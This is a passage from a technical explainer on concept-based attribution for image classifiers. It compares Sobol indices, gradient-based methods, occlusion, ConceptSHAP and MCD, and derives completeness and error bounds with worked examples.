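Fel and colleagues chose a different perturbation method for *CRAFT*, based on sensitivity analysis, the study of how variation in a model's inputs produces variation in its output. They argue that neural network gradients are noisy, and that a directional derivative gets noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output.

The procedure again multiplies the coefficients by a random mask $M$, with each entry drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1. Each mask gives one output, $Y = y(u \odot M)$, and many masks give a spread of outputs with some variance. To score concept $i$, one holds the mask entries of all the other concepts fixed, varies only $M_i$, and measures the variance that remains. Averaging this over many settings of the other concepts and dividing by the full variance gives the total Sobol index:

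$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

$M_{\sim i}$ stands for all mask entries except the $i$-th. An index of 0 means that changing the amount of the concept never affects the output, and an index of 1 means that all of the variation in the output involves the concept.

The word "total" refers to interactions. Because the mask entries are independent, one can split $Y$ in a unique way into a constant, a term for each concept alone, a term for each pair, a term for each group of three, and so on. This is the Hoeffding decomposition. Its terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $Y$, and each term has a share of that variance. With two concepts the shares satisfy

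$$S_1 + S_2 + S_{12} = 1, \qquad S_1^T = S_1 + S_{12}, \qquad S_2^T = S_2 + S_{12}$$

The share $S_{12}$ covers effects that neither concept produces alone. Both total indices include it, so they can add up to more than 1.

The full decomposition of 25 concepts has over 33 million terms. CRAFT avoids computing them by using the Jansen estimator, which compares the outputs for pairs of masks that differ only in entry $i$. Half the average squared difference between the two outputs estimates the numerator of $S_i^T$. The masks come from a sequence that covers the range more evenly than random draws do, which reduces the number of runs needed. The method still takes more computation than one gradient. With 32 starting masks, the setting in the 2023 framework, 25 concepts would require more than 800 runs of the head for one image.

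Fel and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores by removing or adding concepts in the order each method ranked them. On 100,000 ImageNet images, the class score changed faster under the Sobol order, as it also did with dictionaries from PCA and two other factorizations. Bhusal and colleagues cite this result as their reason for using Sobol indices in FACE.

TCAV is a weak baseline for ranking concepts because it discards the size of each concept's effect. The comparison supports choosing Sobol indices over TCAV, but it doesn't show that they work better than gradient times input or occlusion, which also use effect size.

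### What happens at the last layer

All these formulas become simple when the cut falls just before the last layer. The head then consists of one weighted sum, $g(a) = a \cdot w + b$, where $w$ holds the classifier's weights for the class and $b$ is a constant called the bias. Substituting the rebuilt activation gives

$$y = \Big(\sum_i u_i v_i\Big) \cdot w + b = b + \sum_i c_i, \qquad c_i = u_i \,(v_i \cdot w)$$

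The contribution of concept $i$ to the logit, $c_i$, is the amount of the concept in the image, $u_i$, multiplied by the classifier's weight for the concept, $v_i \cdot w$. The rebuilt logit is exactly the sum of these contributions and the bias, with no interactions between concepts.

The same holds for ICE. Kůr and colleagues show that a concept's contribution in ICE is its average coefficient over the positions multiplied by its weight. They also point out that converting the logits to probabilities generally breaks the linearity. The probability of "zebra" therefore generally can't be explained by the simple sum that explains its logit.

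Consider an image with three concepts, where

$$u = (4, 1, 1), \qquad (v_1 \cdot w,\ v_2 \cdot w,\ v_3 \cdot w) = (1, 2, -3), \qquad b = 0$$

The contributions are $c = (4, 2, -3)$ and the logit is 3. The first concept contributes more than the second because it is more plentiful, even though its weight is smaller. The third lowers the logit, as water might for the class "St Bernard".

| Method | Score of concept $i$ at the last layer | Scores in the example | Ranking |
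|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | $v_i \cdot w$ | 1, 2, −3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion | $c_i$ | 4, 2, −3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| RISE | $b + \tfrac12\big(\sum_j c_j + c_i\big)$ | 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Sobol indices | $c_i^2 / \sum_j c_j^2$ | 16/29, 4/29, 9/29 | 1, 3, 2 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | none |

The gradient of a linear head is the same everywhere, so averaging it over noisy inputs doesn't change it, and SmoothGrad equals the gradient. VarGrad can't rank concepts because the gradient has no variance, which gives every concept a score of 0. The derivative along a concept vector is also the same for every image, so it is positive for all of them or for none, and TCAV gives every concept with a nonzero weight a score of exactly 1 or 0.

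In RISE, each mask entry averages ½, so a concept's score includes its full contribution plus half of every other concept's. In the example, the third concept scores 0 even though it lowers the logit by 3. RISE scores are good for ranking concepts, but they don't measure each concept's contribution.

The Sobol formula follows from the variance of a sum. A number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has variance 1/12, so masking concept $i$ adds $c_i^2/12$ to the variance of the output, and the factor of 1/12 cancels in the ratio. Squaring removes the sign, so the third concept ranks above the second even though the third lowers the class score and the second raises it. Squaring also exaggerates differences, so the first concept has four times the index of the second but contributes only twice as much.

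The appendix by Fel and colleagues gives the integrated gradients score for the last layer as $\tfrac12 c_i$, but the correct score is $c_i$. The factor of one half comes from differentiating the output at $\alpha u$ with respect to $u$, which introduces an extra $\alpha$ that averages ½ along the path. Integrated gradients instead uses the gradient evaluated at $\alpha u$, with respect to the coefficients there. For a linear head, this gradient is $v_i \cdot w$ along the whole path, so its average is also $v_i \cdot w$. Halving every score preserves the ranking but changes the sum, so the scores in the example would add up to 1.5 instead of the logit of 3.

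The table also includes both global and local attributions for a linear model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes the coefficients of a linear regression as a global attribution and the coefficients times the inputs as a local one. Similarly, $v_i \cdot w$ describes how the classifier weights a concept in every image, and $c_i$ describes what the concept contributed in one image. The gradient's ranking explains a particular decision poorly, mainly because it relies on a global quantity.

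One can summarise the local scores of individual images to describe a concept's importance for a whole class. Fel and colleagues count how often each concept scores highest in the images of a class, and call this its prevalence. They also compute the classifier's accuracy on the images where the concept scores highest, and call this its reliability. A concept can be prevalent without being reliable, for instance if it scores highest in many images that the network misclassifies.

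### Why four methods are optimal there

Fel and colleagues judge a ranking by removing concepts in order of importance. In their C-Deletion test, one sets the coefficient of the top-ranked concept to zero, then that of the next one as well, and records the output each time. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so lower values are better. The three rankings in the example give these logits:

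| Ranking method | Order of removal | At the start | After one removal | After two | After three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Sobol indices | 1, 3, 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The Sobol order does worst because its second step removes a concept that was lowering the logit, which then rises from −1 back to 2. The gradient order does better, but it removes a contribution of 2 before a contribution of 4, so its first step does not lower the logit as far as it could.

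No other order can give a result below −1. After $n$ removals, the logit equals its starting value minus the contributions removed so far, so it is lowest when the $n$ largest contributions have been removed. Always removing the largest remaining contribution reaches this minimum for every $n$. Ranking by $c_i$ therefore gives the lowest curve at every step, and so the lowest sum or area.

This is the content of Theorem 3.1 in the 2023 framework. It states that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all reach the best possible C-Deletion result when the concepts come from the next-to-last layer. They also reach the best C-Insertion result, where one starts from zero and adds concepts, and higher outputs are better. The general condition concerns only the order of the scores:

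$$c_i \ge c_j \ \Rightarrow\ \varphi_i(u) \ge \varphi_j(u) \quad \text{for every pair of concepts}$$

Three of the four methods return $c_i$ itself. RISE returns half of $c_i$ plus a constant that is the same for every concept, so the ranking is unchanged. Fel and colleagues prove the theorem with matroids, structures in which taking the best remaining item at each step always gives the best set of each size. For a plain sum, the argument in the previous paragraph is enough.

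As written, the condition is slightly too weak. Scores that are all equal satisfy it, so VarGrad's all-zero scores would count as optimal, even though concepts would then be removed in random order. The theorem must also require that a concept with a strictly larger contribution gets a strictly larger score, a requirement the four named methods meet.

Theorem 3.2 covers C-μFidelity, a test that depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The test removes random groups of concepts, all of the same size, from the image and measures the correlation between each group's summed scores and the resulting drop in output. At the last layer, the drop is exactly the sum of the group's contributions, so any score of the form $\alpha c_i + \beta$, with a positive $\alpha$ and the same $\beta$ for every concept, gives a perfect correlation of 1. The constant $\beta$ does not affect the correlation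 because it adds the same amount to every group's total. All four methods produce scores of this form.

In the three-concept example, removing concepts 1 and 2 lowers the logit by 6, removing concepts 1 and 3 lowers it by 1, and removing concepts 2 and 3 raises it by 1. Gradient times input predicts these changes exactly. The correlation is about 0.89 for the gradient and 0.37 for Sobol indices.

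Sobol indices fail here only because one contribution is negative and squaring removes its sign. If every concept in an image counts in favour of the class, squaring preserves the order, and Sobol indices produce the same optimal deletion and insertion curves as the other four methods. They would still usually fall short of a perfect C-μFidelity, because squares are not linear in the contributions. Whether losing the sign is a defect depends on the purpose. Someone looking for every concept that moves the score may want one that strongly opposes the class ranked near the top, whereas the deletion test treats it as the last to remove.

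The theorems are less impressive than the word "optimal" suggests, because the output at the last layer is a sum of known terms and the tests check whether a method orders or reproduces those terms. Occlusion performs nearly the same operation as the deletion test, one concept at a time. The theorems are still useful in practice because they show that, at this layer, one can multiply each coefficient by its weight instead of estimating importance with masks or noise. Fel and colleagues use integrated gradients with NMF at this layer, but gradient times input would have given them the same scores with about a thirtieth of the computation.

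### Earlier layers and interacting concepts

If the network is cut at an earlier layer, the head contains ReLU functions and further layers. A concept's effect then depends on the image and on which other concepts are present, so it has no fixed weight $v_i \cdot w$. Methods that agree at the last layer can give very different importance estimates at earlier layers.

Two invented heads make the differences visible. Each takes two concepts, wheels and windows, with coefficients $u = (1, 1)$, and each returns a "car" score of 1. The first head needs both concepts, and the second is satisfied with either:

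$$y_{\text{both}} = \max(0,\ u_1 + u_2 - 1), \qquad y_{\text{either}} = \min(1,\ u_1 + u_2)$$

Wheels and windows play the same role in each formula, so they always receive equal scores.

| Score of each concept | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 |
| Insertion | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| Total Sobol index | 0.6 | 0.6 |

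When the head needs both concepts, removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion assigns each an importance of 1, for a total of 2. When either concept is enough, removing one doesn't change the score, so occlusion assigns both an importance of 0. This wrongly suggests that wheels and windows don't matter, even though the score depends only on them. Insertion has the opposite problem, assigning each concept 0 when both are needed and 1 when either is enough. Integrated gradients assigns each concept 0.5 in both cases, which is a fair split but hides the difference between the two heads.

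Gradient times input agrees with occlusion in this table only because of the example's position on each curve. In the earlier stripe example, gradient times input was 0 while occlusion was 1. *ConceptM3oE* (2026), which applies gradient times input to the concepts of a model for tissue images, states that the method is a local linear approximation and does not measure what would happen if a concept were absent. Measuring that requires an experiment that removes the concept.

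CRAFT uses random masks to estimate Sobol indices, which measure how much of the output's variance each concept accounts for. For the head that needs both concepts, wheels alone account for 40% of the variance, windows alone for another 40%, and their combination for the remaining 20%. A concept's total index is its own share plus the combined share, which comes to 0.6 for each. The "either" head has the same indices because swapping presence and absence turns one head into the other. The Sobol indices therefore capture the importance of wheels in the second case, which occlusion misses. However, the total index doesn't show whether a head needs both concepts or only one of them. Comparing occlusion with insertion does, because occlusion gives the larger value in the first case and insertion in the second.

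Averaging over masks also has a drawback. Most masks weaken several concepts at once, so the index describes the head's behaviour over many partly emptied activations, many of them unlike anything a photograph would produce. This doesn't matter at the last layer, because a linear head treats all activations alike. At an earlier layer, the index mixes the network's response to this image with its response to unusual inputs. Occlusion changes only one concept, so it stays closer to the image. Other methods assign credit differently. For example, Yeh and colleagues' ConceptSHAP divides a completeness score among the concepts.

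Fel and colleagues tested importance scores from eight attribution methods at four successive blocks of a ResNet50. On average, the results on all three tests improved towards the end of the network. Nonlinear heads are one likely reason. But the dictionary also changes from block to block, and the extraction metrics were also better at the last block, so the trend can't be attributed to the importance calculation alone.

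Another way to avoid the problem is to build a network in which contributions are exact at every layer. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) criticise importance scores computed after training as approximations that may not match the model's decision. They use B-cos layers, which have no bias terms and in effect multiply each input by a matrix that depends on that input. A sparse autoencoder inside the network turns activations into concept coefficients, and the model predicts only from the activations rebuilt from those coefficients. For a given image, the remaining layers reduce to one matrix, so the logit is again a sum of coefficients times weights, even for concepts from an early layer. In one photograph, an early "yellow" concept supplies 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. The researchers report that these contributions outperform existing approximate measures of concept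 importance.

Even if the sum is exact, removing "yellow" could lower the logit by much more or much less than 4.3%. The weights in the sum depend on the coefficients, so removing "yellow" would also change the weights of the other concepts.

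## When do the concepts account for the whole prediction?

Importance scores describe the rebuilt prediction, $g(uV^\top)$, which can differ from the network's output for the photograph. This gap depends on what the dictionary leaves out and how much the missing part affects the head's output. Researchers have measured the gap, included it in the explanation as an extra term, and calculated upper limits for it.

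### Completeness as recovered accuracy

Yeh and colleagues measure the gap by testing how well the network classifies images when its head receives only information about the concepts. They first score how closely each part of an image matches each concept. In a late convolutional layer, the parts are the grid positions, and the score is the inner product of the part's activation and the concept vector, both scaled to length one. A low inner product means only that the part doesn't resemble the concept, so they set every score below a threshold to zero. They then rescale each part's list of scores to length one.

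The head can't process these scores, $s(x)$, directly. A small network $D$, the decoder, turns them back into an activation. Yeh and colleagues give it 500 hidden units and train it so that the unchanged head $g$ picks the correct class as often as possible. The completeness score compares the resulting accuracy with that of the full network:

$$\eta = \frac{\max_D\ \operatorname{acc}\big(g(D(s(x)))\big) - r}{\operatorname{acc}\big(f(x)\big) - r}$$

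Here $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. A completeness of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they give the same accuracy as the full activations. One of the networks in the paper distinguishes 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 2%. If the rebuilt activations gave 79% (an invented figure), the completeness would be 0.77/0.88, or 0.875.

A set of concepts can be almost useless for predicting a model's output until the last concept is added. Suppose $m$ properties each appear independently in half of all images, and a model outputs 1 when an odd number of them is present. Knowing all but one of the properties allows no better than a random guess at the output, so the completeness of $m-1$ concepts is 0. Adding the last one raises it to 1. Yeh and colleagues use this example to argue that one has to judge concepts as a set.

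A weakness of this definition is that it measures agreement with the correct labels rather than with the network's own outputs. If the network classifies the astronaut as a shovel, a decoded activation that leads to the correct label raises $\eta$, even though it removes the error that someone might want to explain. In principle, $\eta$ could exceed 1 if the decoder corrected enough of the network's mistakes.

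Yeh and colleagues keep the original head instead of using a new classifier, so that the score depends on the network under study. But a decoder with 500 hidden units could still learn to recognise the class from the concept scores and produce a typical activation for that class, which the head would then classify correctly. A high score therefore shows that the concepts carry enough information to identify the class, but not that the network uses the information in that form.

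### Finding concepts that are complete and readable

Yeh and colleagues also turned completeness into a method for finding concepts. They adjust the concept vectors and the decoder together, with the network fixed, to maximise

$$\log P\big(y \mid g(D(s(x)))\big) + R(V)$$

The first term is the log probability that the head assigns to the correct class $y$. It stands in for accuracy, which changes in jumps and is hard to optimise directly.

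The objective includes a second term because completeness alone doesn't favour concepts that people can interpret. Two vectors that mix fur and grass in different proportions can carry the same information as one vector for fur and one for grass. The regularizer $R$ therefore rewards alignment between each concept vector and the image patches that match it best, and penalises similarity between different concept vectors. The first part should give each concept a coherent set of example patches, and the second should prevent duplicates.

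Yeh and colleagues tested whether the method finds the right concepts by generating images for which they knew the answer. Each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and positions, with each kind appearing with probability one half. Every image had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was positive when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. A good method should return the first five shapes and none of the other ten.

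Each method returned five concepts. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten best-matching patches for each concept and chose the shape they shared. Each student judged two methods, so each method had eight judges. Yeh and colleagues also automatically computed an alignment score, which is the average accuracy of detecting each relevant shape with its best-matching concept vector.

| | ACE, square patches | ACE, segments | PCA | k-means | Yeh and colleagues |
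|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant shapes identified, out of 5 | 3.0 | 2.75 | 3.88 | 3.75 | 5.0 |
| Answers matching the most common answer, out of 5 | 4.63 | 4.75 | 4.38 | 4.75 | 5.0 |
| Automatic alignment score | 0.74 | – | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The second row shows that with ACE's segments, the students nearly always agreed on the shape, but it was often irrelevant to the labels or already covered by another concept. So people can easily recognise a concept that adds nothing to the explanation.

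In this test, the method had several advantages that it would lack on photographs. The researchers knew that five concepts were enough, the shapes had clear outlines, and each patch was easy to name. PCA and k-means also had no access to the labels or the head, so they couldn't distinguish relevant shapes from irrelevant ones. The test fairly demonstrates the benefit of using predictions to find concepts, but it doesn't show how large that benefit is when concepts overlap and blend.

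On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, Yeh and colleagues started with 70 concepts and had 53 left after removing near-duplicates. Their method again had the highest completeness of those they compared, as expected, since it was the only one trained to maximise completeness. It did much worse without the completeness term, which confirms that this term is responsible for the advantage. Because the concepts came from all classes at once, some were shared between classes. A grass concept, for example, was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

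### Dividing completeness among the concepts

Completeness belongs to a whole set of concepts, so it doesn't reveal how much each one contributes. Yeh and colleagues divide it with ConceptSHAP, which applies Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among the players. One imagines adding the concepts one at a time, records how much completeness rises when concept $i$ joins, and averages this gain over all possible orders:

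$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

$C$ is the full set of $m$ concepts, $S$ is the group already present when concept $i$ joins, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the concepts in $S$ come before $i$.

Two overlapping concepts, such as fur and paws, might each have a completeness of 0.6 alone and 0.8 together. Whichever concept is added first contributes 0.6, and the second contributes 0.2. ConceptSHAP gives each concept the average, 0.4, so the two scores add up to the joint completeness of 0.8. But removing either concept from the pair lowers completeness by only 0.2, because the other supplies most of the same information. ConceptSHAP scores are therefore a poor estimate of the effect of removing one concept.

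When concepts work only in combination, each concept's importance score is smaller than the loss from removing it. In the odd-number example with two properties, each property has a completeness of 0 alone, and the two together have a completeness of 1. Each receives a score of 0.5, although removing either would reduce completeness from 1 to 0.

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four conditions at once. They add up to the total completeness, and two concepts that are interchangeable in every group get the same score. A concept that never changes the completeness gets zero. If a completeness measure is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. This last condition lets Yeh and colleagues calculate a concept's score for each class, and the weighted average of these is its overall score.

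The conditions don't protect against a badly divided dictionary. If extraction returns the fur concept twice, each copy has a completeness of 0.6 alone and the pair still has 0.6, so each copy receives an importance of 0.3. Fur then looks half as important as it would with a single vector. An exact calculation also needs a completeness score for every subset of concepts, and 53 concepts have about nine million billion subsets, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the values by regression from a sample.

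Yeh and colleagues also tested the scores on a network that classifies film reviews, using four concepts with a joint completeness of 0.97. Adding phrases typical of the first concept, such as "wasting my time", to every review lowered the average score for the positive class from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases from the second concept, a milder kind of criticism, lowered it only to 0.364. But the second concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. They suggest that it helps to identify weakly negative reviews that the first concept misses. ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept helps to recover the correct classes across a dataset, not how strongly it changes the score of one input.

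### Concepts as subspaces, with a residual

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* by Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) avoids training a decoder by keeping the part of the activation that the concepts don't cover. It also allows a concept to occupy a subspace of several dimensions, such as a plane, whereas other methods use a single direction. Variations of one concept, such as long and short fur, can then share a subspace even if they point in different directions.

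MCD first sorts the activations at the positions of the last feature map into clusters. It expresses each activation as a weighted sum of as few other activations as possible. Activations in the same subspace can easily be built from each other, so MCD groups those that appear in each other's sums, even if they are far apart. PCA then finds the main directions within each cluster, and these span the concept's subspace. All directions perpendicular to every concept form one further subspace, the residual.

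Together, the concept subspaces and the residual cover the whole activation space, so one can split any activation into one part per concept plus a residual part $a^\perp$. If the head is a weighted sum with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the logit splits in the same way:

$$a = a^1 + \dots + a^n + a^\perp \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x) = b + a^1 \cdot w + \dots + a^n \cdot w + a^\perp \cdot w$$

The sum is exact because the head processes the original activation, written as a sum of parts, rather than an approximate reconstruction. For the split to be unique, each concept subspace must share only zero with the span of all the others. Vielhaben and colleagues require only that each pair of subspaces share only zero, which does not guarantee uniqueness. For example, three different lines through the origin of a plane meet only at zero, but each point in the plane can be written as a sum of points on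 those lines in many ways.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, the class weights are $w = (1, 2, 2)$ and the bias is zero. The "fur" concept is the plane of the first two coordinates, and the third coordinate is the residual. The activation $(3, 1, 2)$ splits into $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$. Fur contributes $3 + 2 = 5$ to the logit and the residual contributes 4. Their sum is 9, which is exactly the network's output, but nearly half of it comes from the residual, which no named concept explains.

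### What an unnamed residual costs

By algebra, the contributions of the concepts and the residual would add up exactly to the logit for any set of concepts, even randomly chosen subspaces. With no concepts, the residual would be the whole activation, and the sum would still be exact. One could make NMF exact in the same way at the last layer by including the contribution of its reconstruction error in the sum. The useful information is how much of the prediction the residual accounts for.

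Vielhaben and colleagues measure this with their own completeness score, which compares the residual part of the class weights, $w^\perp$, with the full weights:

$$\eta_{\text{MCD}} = 1 - \frac{\lVert w^\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

In the example, $w^\perp = (0, 0, 2)$, so the score is $1 - 4/9$, or about 0.56. Computing the score requires no images or training, but it doesn't measure how much the residual contributes for a particular image. The residual would contribute nothing for the activation $(3, 1, 0)$ and everything for $(0, 0, 2)$. Squaring also makes the residual look smaller, since it has 44% of the squared length of $w$ but two thirds of its length.

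In most of their experiments, Vielhaben and colleagues added concepts until the score reached 0.5, which left half of the squared weight in the residual. On a ResNet50 with a recent training recipe, this took an average of 4.8 concepts over ten ImageNet classes, compared with 146.7 single directions from PCA. They conclude that MCD gives much more concise explanations, which is true if one counts concepts but not if one counts dimensions. Each MCD concept had about 44 dimensions, so the 4.8 concepts used roughly 210, more than PCA needed. A reader sees five sets of example images and can't tell which of the 44 directions within a concept affected the score. Still, the concepts are clearly related to the decision, because random subspaces with 210 of the 2,048 dimensions would cover only about 10% of the squared weight.

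The size of the residual also depends on the network. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts covered 0.89 of the squared weight for an older ResNet50 but only 0.49 for the ResNet50 with the newer training recipe. Vielhaben and colleagues take this as a sign that the second network has a richer activation space.

A residual can be harmless, as in the paper's explanation of a police van, where it corresponds mainly to the background and is the only item that lowers the logit. But its contribution is a single number for everything the named concepts leave out, so large effects inside it can cancel. If one unnamed property adds 10 to the logit and another subtracts 9, the explanation shows a residual of 1, which a reader would reasonably ignore. The paper's deletion test can't detect this because it removes the regions of the named concepts and leaves the residual's regions in place.

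Still, listing the residual makes an explanation more transparent. In the example, it shows that 4 of the 9 points are unexplained. A reader who saw only "fur: 5" might think 5 was the whole score.

### Making the subspaces easier to recognise

Vielhaben and colleagues deliberately left out the term that Yeh and colleagues added to make concepts coherent, arguing that such a term can make a trained network look easier to interpret than it is. They admit that their concepts may confuse non-experts, because networks probably don't rely entirely on features that people would use.

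Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, tested how confusing MCD's concepts are and proposed a variant called HU-MCD. It keeps the subspaces, the residual and the clustering method, but changes the image pieces used in the calculation. MCD uses positions in the feature map, which appear as blocky regions that cut across objects. HU-MCD instead uses segments outlined by the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on human-annotated outlines, and keeps every segment that covers at least 1% of the image.

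HU-MCD hides the area around a segment by passing a mask through the network along with the image, so that each layer discards values that depend only on the hidden area. The masking starts after the first convolutional layer, which lets a narrow band of the surroundings through and preserves the outline of small objects such as tyres. In the researchers' comparison, this gave better deletion and insertion results than filling the area with grey, as ACE does.

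In the study, 41 participants matched a highlighted region of an image to one of five groups of example images, each representing a concept of the same class. They chose the right group in 70% of cases with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD. They called half of MCD's concepts recognisable, a larger share than for ACE, but the concepts of one class looked so similar that participants could hardly tell them apart. People who scored below 20%, the chance level, were excluded, so the true averages may be somewhat lower.

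The improvement has a drawback that Vielhaben and colleagues had already pointed out in ACE. The segments come from an algorithm that works independently of the classifier, so they may not match the distinctions the classifier makes. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders to find bias in image collections, HU-MCD mostly finds objects and backgrounds, such as "airplane tail" or "sky", and is less effective at finding textures, colours and subtypes. This would be a serious limitation for networks that rely on texture.

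HU-MCD calculates contributions separately for each masked segment, so they add up to the logit that the network would give that segment. The segments' logits generally don't add up to the logit of the whole photograph, because the earlier layers are nonlinear and normally combine information from neighbouring regions.

The residual remains large. The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) lists scores of 0.65 to 0.79 on MCD's completeness measure for the ten classes, with 11 to 20 clusters each, so 21% to 35% of the squared class weight is outside every named concept. HU-MCD's deletion and insertion tests exclude the segments that belong to the residual, as does MCD's deletion test.

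### How a reconstruction error reaches the prediction

Without the residual, the explanation describes a rebuilt activation that differs from the original. Yeh and colleagues warn that even a small difference may do harm, because neural networks can react strongly to tiny changes in an image and could react the same way to changes at an intermediate layer. In a September 2026 preprint, Kůr and colleagues calculate how much harm the difference can do.

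They define three errors. Let $u(x)$ be the concept coefficients of an image, and let the decoder $D$ turn them back into an activation, which for NMF means $D(u) = uV^\top$. Each error is a root mean square over images, meaning that one squares the error for each image, averages the squares and takes the square root:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{RE} &= \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - D(u(x)) \rVert^2} && \text{(reconstruction error)} \\
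\text{FE} &= \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - g(D(u(x))) \rVert^2} && \text{(fidelity error)} \\
\text{MCE} &= \inf_q \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - q(u(x)) \rVert^2} && \text{(model completeness error)}
\end{aligned}$$

In the last line, $q$ can be any function from the coefficients to the output, and the error is the lowest that any such function can reach. This differs from the score of Yeh and colleagues in two ways. The target is the network's own output, so a good explanation of the astronaut has to recover "shovel". The function also doesn't have to use the original head.

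The first inequality holds because the decoder followed by the original head, $g(D(u))$, is one of the functions that $q$ can be. The best $q$ can't do worse than this one, so MCE can't exceed FE.

For the second inequality, one needs to know how far the head's output can move when its input moves a little. Suppose there is a number $L$ such that, for any two activations,

$$\lVert g(a) - g(a') \rVert \le L\,\lVert a - a' \rVert$$

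$L$ is the head's maximum sensitivity, known as its Lipschitz constant. Setting $a$ to the original activation and $a'$ to the rebuilt one shows that the error in the output is at most $L$ times the error in the activation. This holds for every image, so it also holds for the root mean squares, which gives the whole chain:

$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le L \cdot \text{RE}$$

If the head computes a single logit as a weighted sum, $L$ is the length of the weight vector. For $w = (1, 2, 2)$, this is $\sqrt{1 + 4 + 4} = 3$, so a reconstruction error of length 0.5 can shift the logit by at most 1.5. The shift reaches 1.5 only if the error points along $w$. An error perpendicular to $w$, such as one in the direction $(0, 1, -1)$, has no effect because the changes from the second and third coordinates cancel. In the fur example, dropping the residual $(0, 0, 2)$ gives a reconstruction error of 2.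 The logit falls from 9 to 5, so the fidelity error is 4, which is below the limit of $3 \times 2 = 6$.

A perfect reconstruction guarantees complete concepts, and a good one limits how much of the prediction they can miss. But a poor reconstruction may not affect the prediction, as with the St Bernard dictionary that left out grass. The chain therefore justifies minimising reconstruction error, but it doesn't show that this is the best use of a limited number of concepts.

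The definition of model completeness error has its own flaw when applied to a fixed collection of images. If every image has a different list of coefficients, a function can assign each list the right output, like a lookup table. The error is then zero, even for a single concept that has nothing to do with the classes. A meaningful value requires fitting $q$ on some images and measuring the error on others, as Kůr and colleagues do in their experiments.

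### When the contributions add up

Attribution completeness concerns the individual scores. Let $b$ be the output when all coefficients are zero, and let $\varphi_i$ be the importance score of concept $i$. The explanation is complete if $b + \sum_i \varphi_i(x)$ equals $f(x)$, and the *attribution error* is the root mean square of the difference. Two things can go wrong. The rebuilt prediction may differ from the original, which is the fidelity error. The scores may also fail to add up to the rebuilt prediction, which Kůr and colleagues call the *additivity error*. The distance from the first value to the last can't exceed the sum of the two steps between them:

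$$\text{attribution error} \le \text{fidelity error} + \text{additivity error}$$

Suppose the network gives the astronaut a "shovel" score of 10, the rebuilt activation gets 8, and the contributions plus the baseline add up to 7. The attribution error is 3, of which 2 comes from rebuilding the activation and 1 from the gap between the rebuilt activation's score and the sum. If the sum were 9 instead, the two errors would partly cancel, and the attribution error would be 1.

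The additivity error vanishes when both the decoder and the head are linear apart from a constant. The rebuilt logit is then $b + \sum_i c_i$, the baseline plus the contributions from the previous section. Occlusion and gradient times input return exactly these contributions. Insertion does too, because adding concept $i$ to the baseline raises the logit by $c_i$. Only the fidelity error remains, so the attribution error is at most $L$ times the reconstruction error. This covers NMF, PCA, k-means and ordinary sparse autoencoders at the last layer, because their decoders are linear even when the calculation of the coefficients isn't.

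With a nonlinear head, the three rules give different scores, and those scores may not add up to the output. In the earlier example of a head that needs both wheels and windows, the output is 1, but the occlusion scores add up to 2 and the insertion scores to 0.

Integrated gradients avoids this problem, although Kůr and colleagues don't include it in their analysis. As $\alpha$ moves from 0 to 1 along the path $\alpha u$, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i u_i\,\partial y/\partial u_i(\alpha u)$. Adding up these changes over the whole path gives both the sum of the scores and the total change in output:

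$$\sum_i \varphi_i^{\text{IG}}(u) = y(u) - y(0)$$

Its additivity error is zero for any head where the integral exists, apart from the error of approximating the integral with a limited number of points. In the wheels-and-windows example, its scores add up to the correct output of 1.

Attribution completeness checks only the total of the concept scores. Swapping the scores of fur and grass in an explanation of a St Bernard would make the explanation wrong without changing the sum. Checking how a method divides the total among the concepts requires other tests.

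For the three rules they study, Kůr and colleagues limit the additivity error by the curvature of the rebuilt prediction. They assume a number $M$ that limits how fast the gradient of $y$ can change as the coefficients change. Replacing the curved function with a straight one then causes an error of at most $\tfrac{M}{2}\lVert u \rVert^2$ in the total output, and at most the same again in the individual scores taken together. Combining the two and averaging over images gives

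$$\text{additivity error} \le M\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(x) \rVert^4}$$

### How close the limits are on a real network

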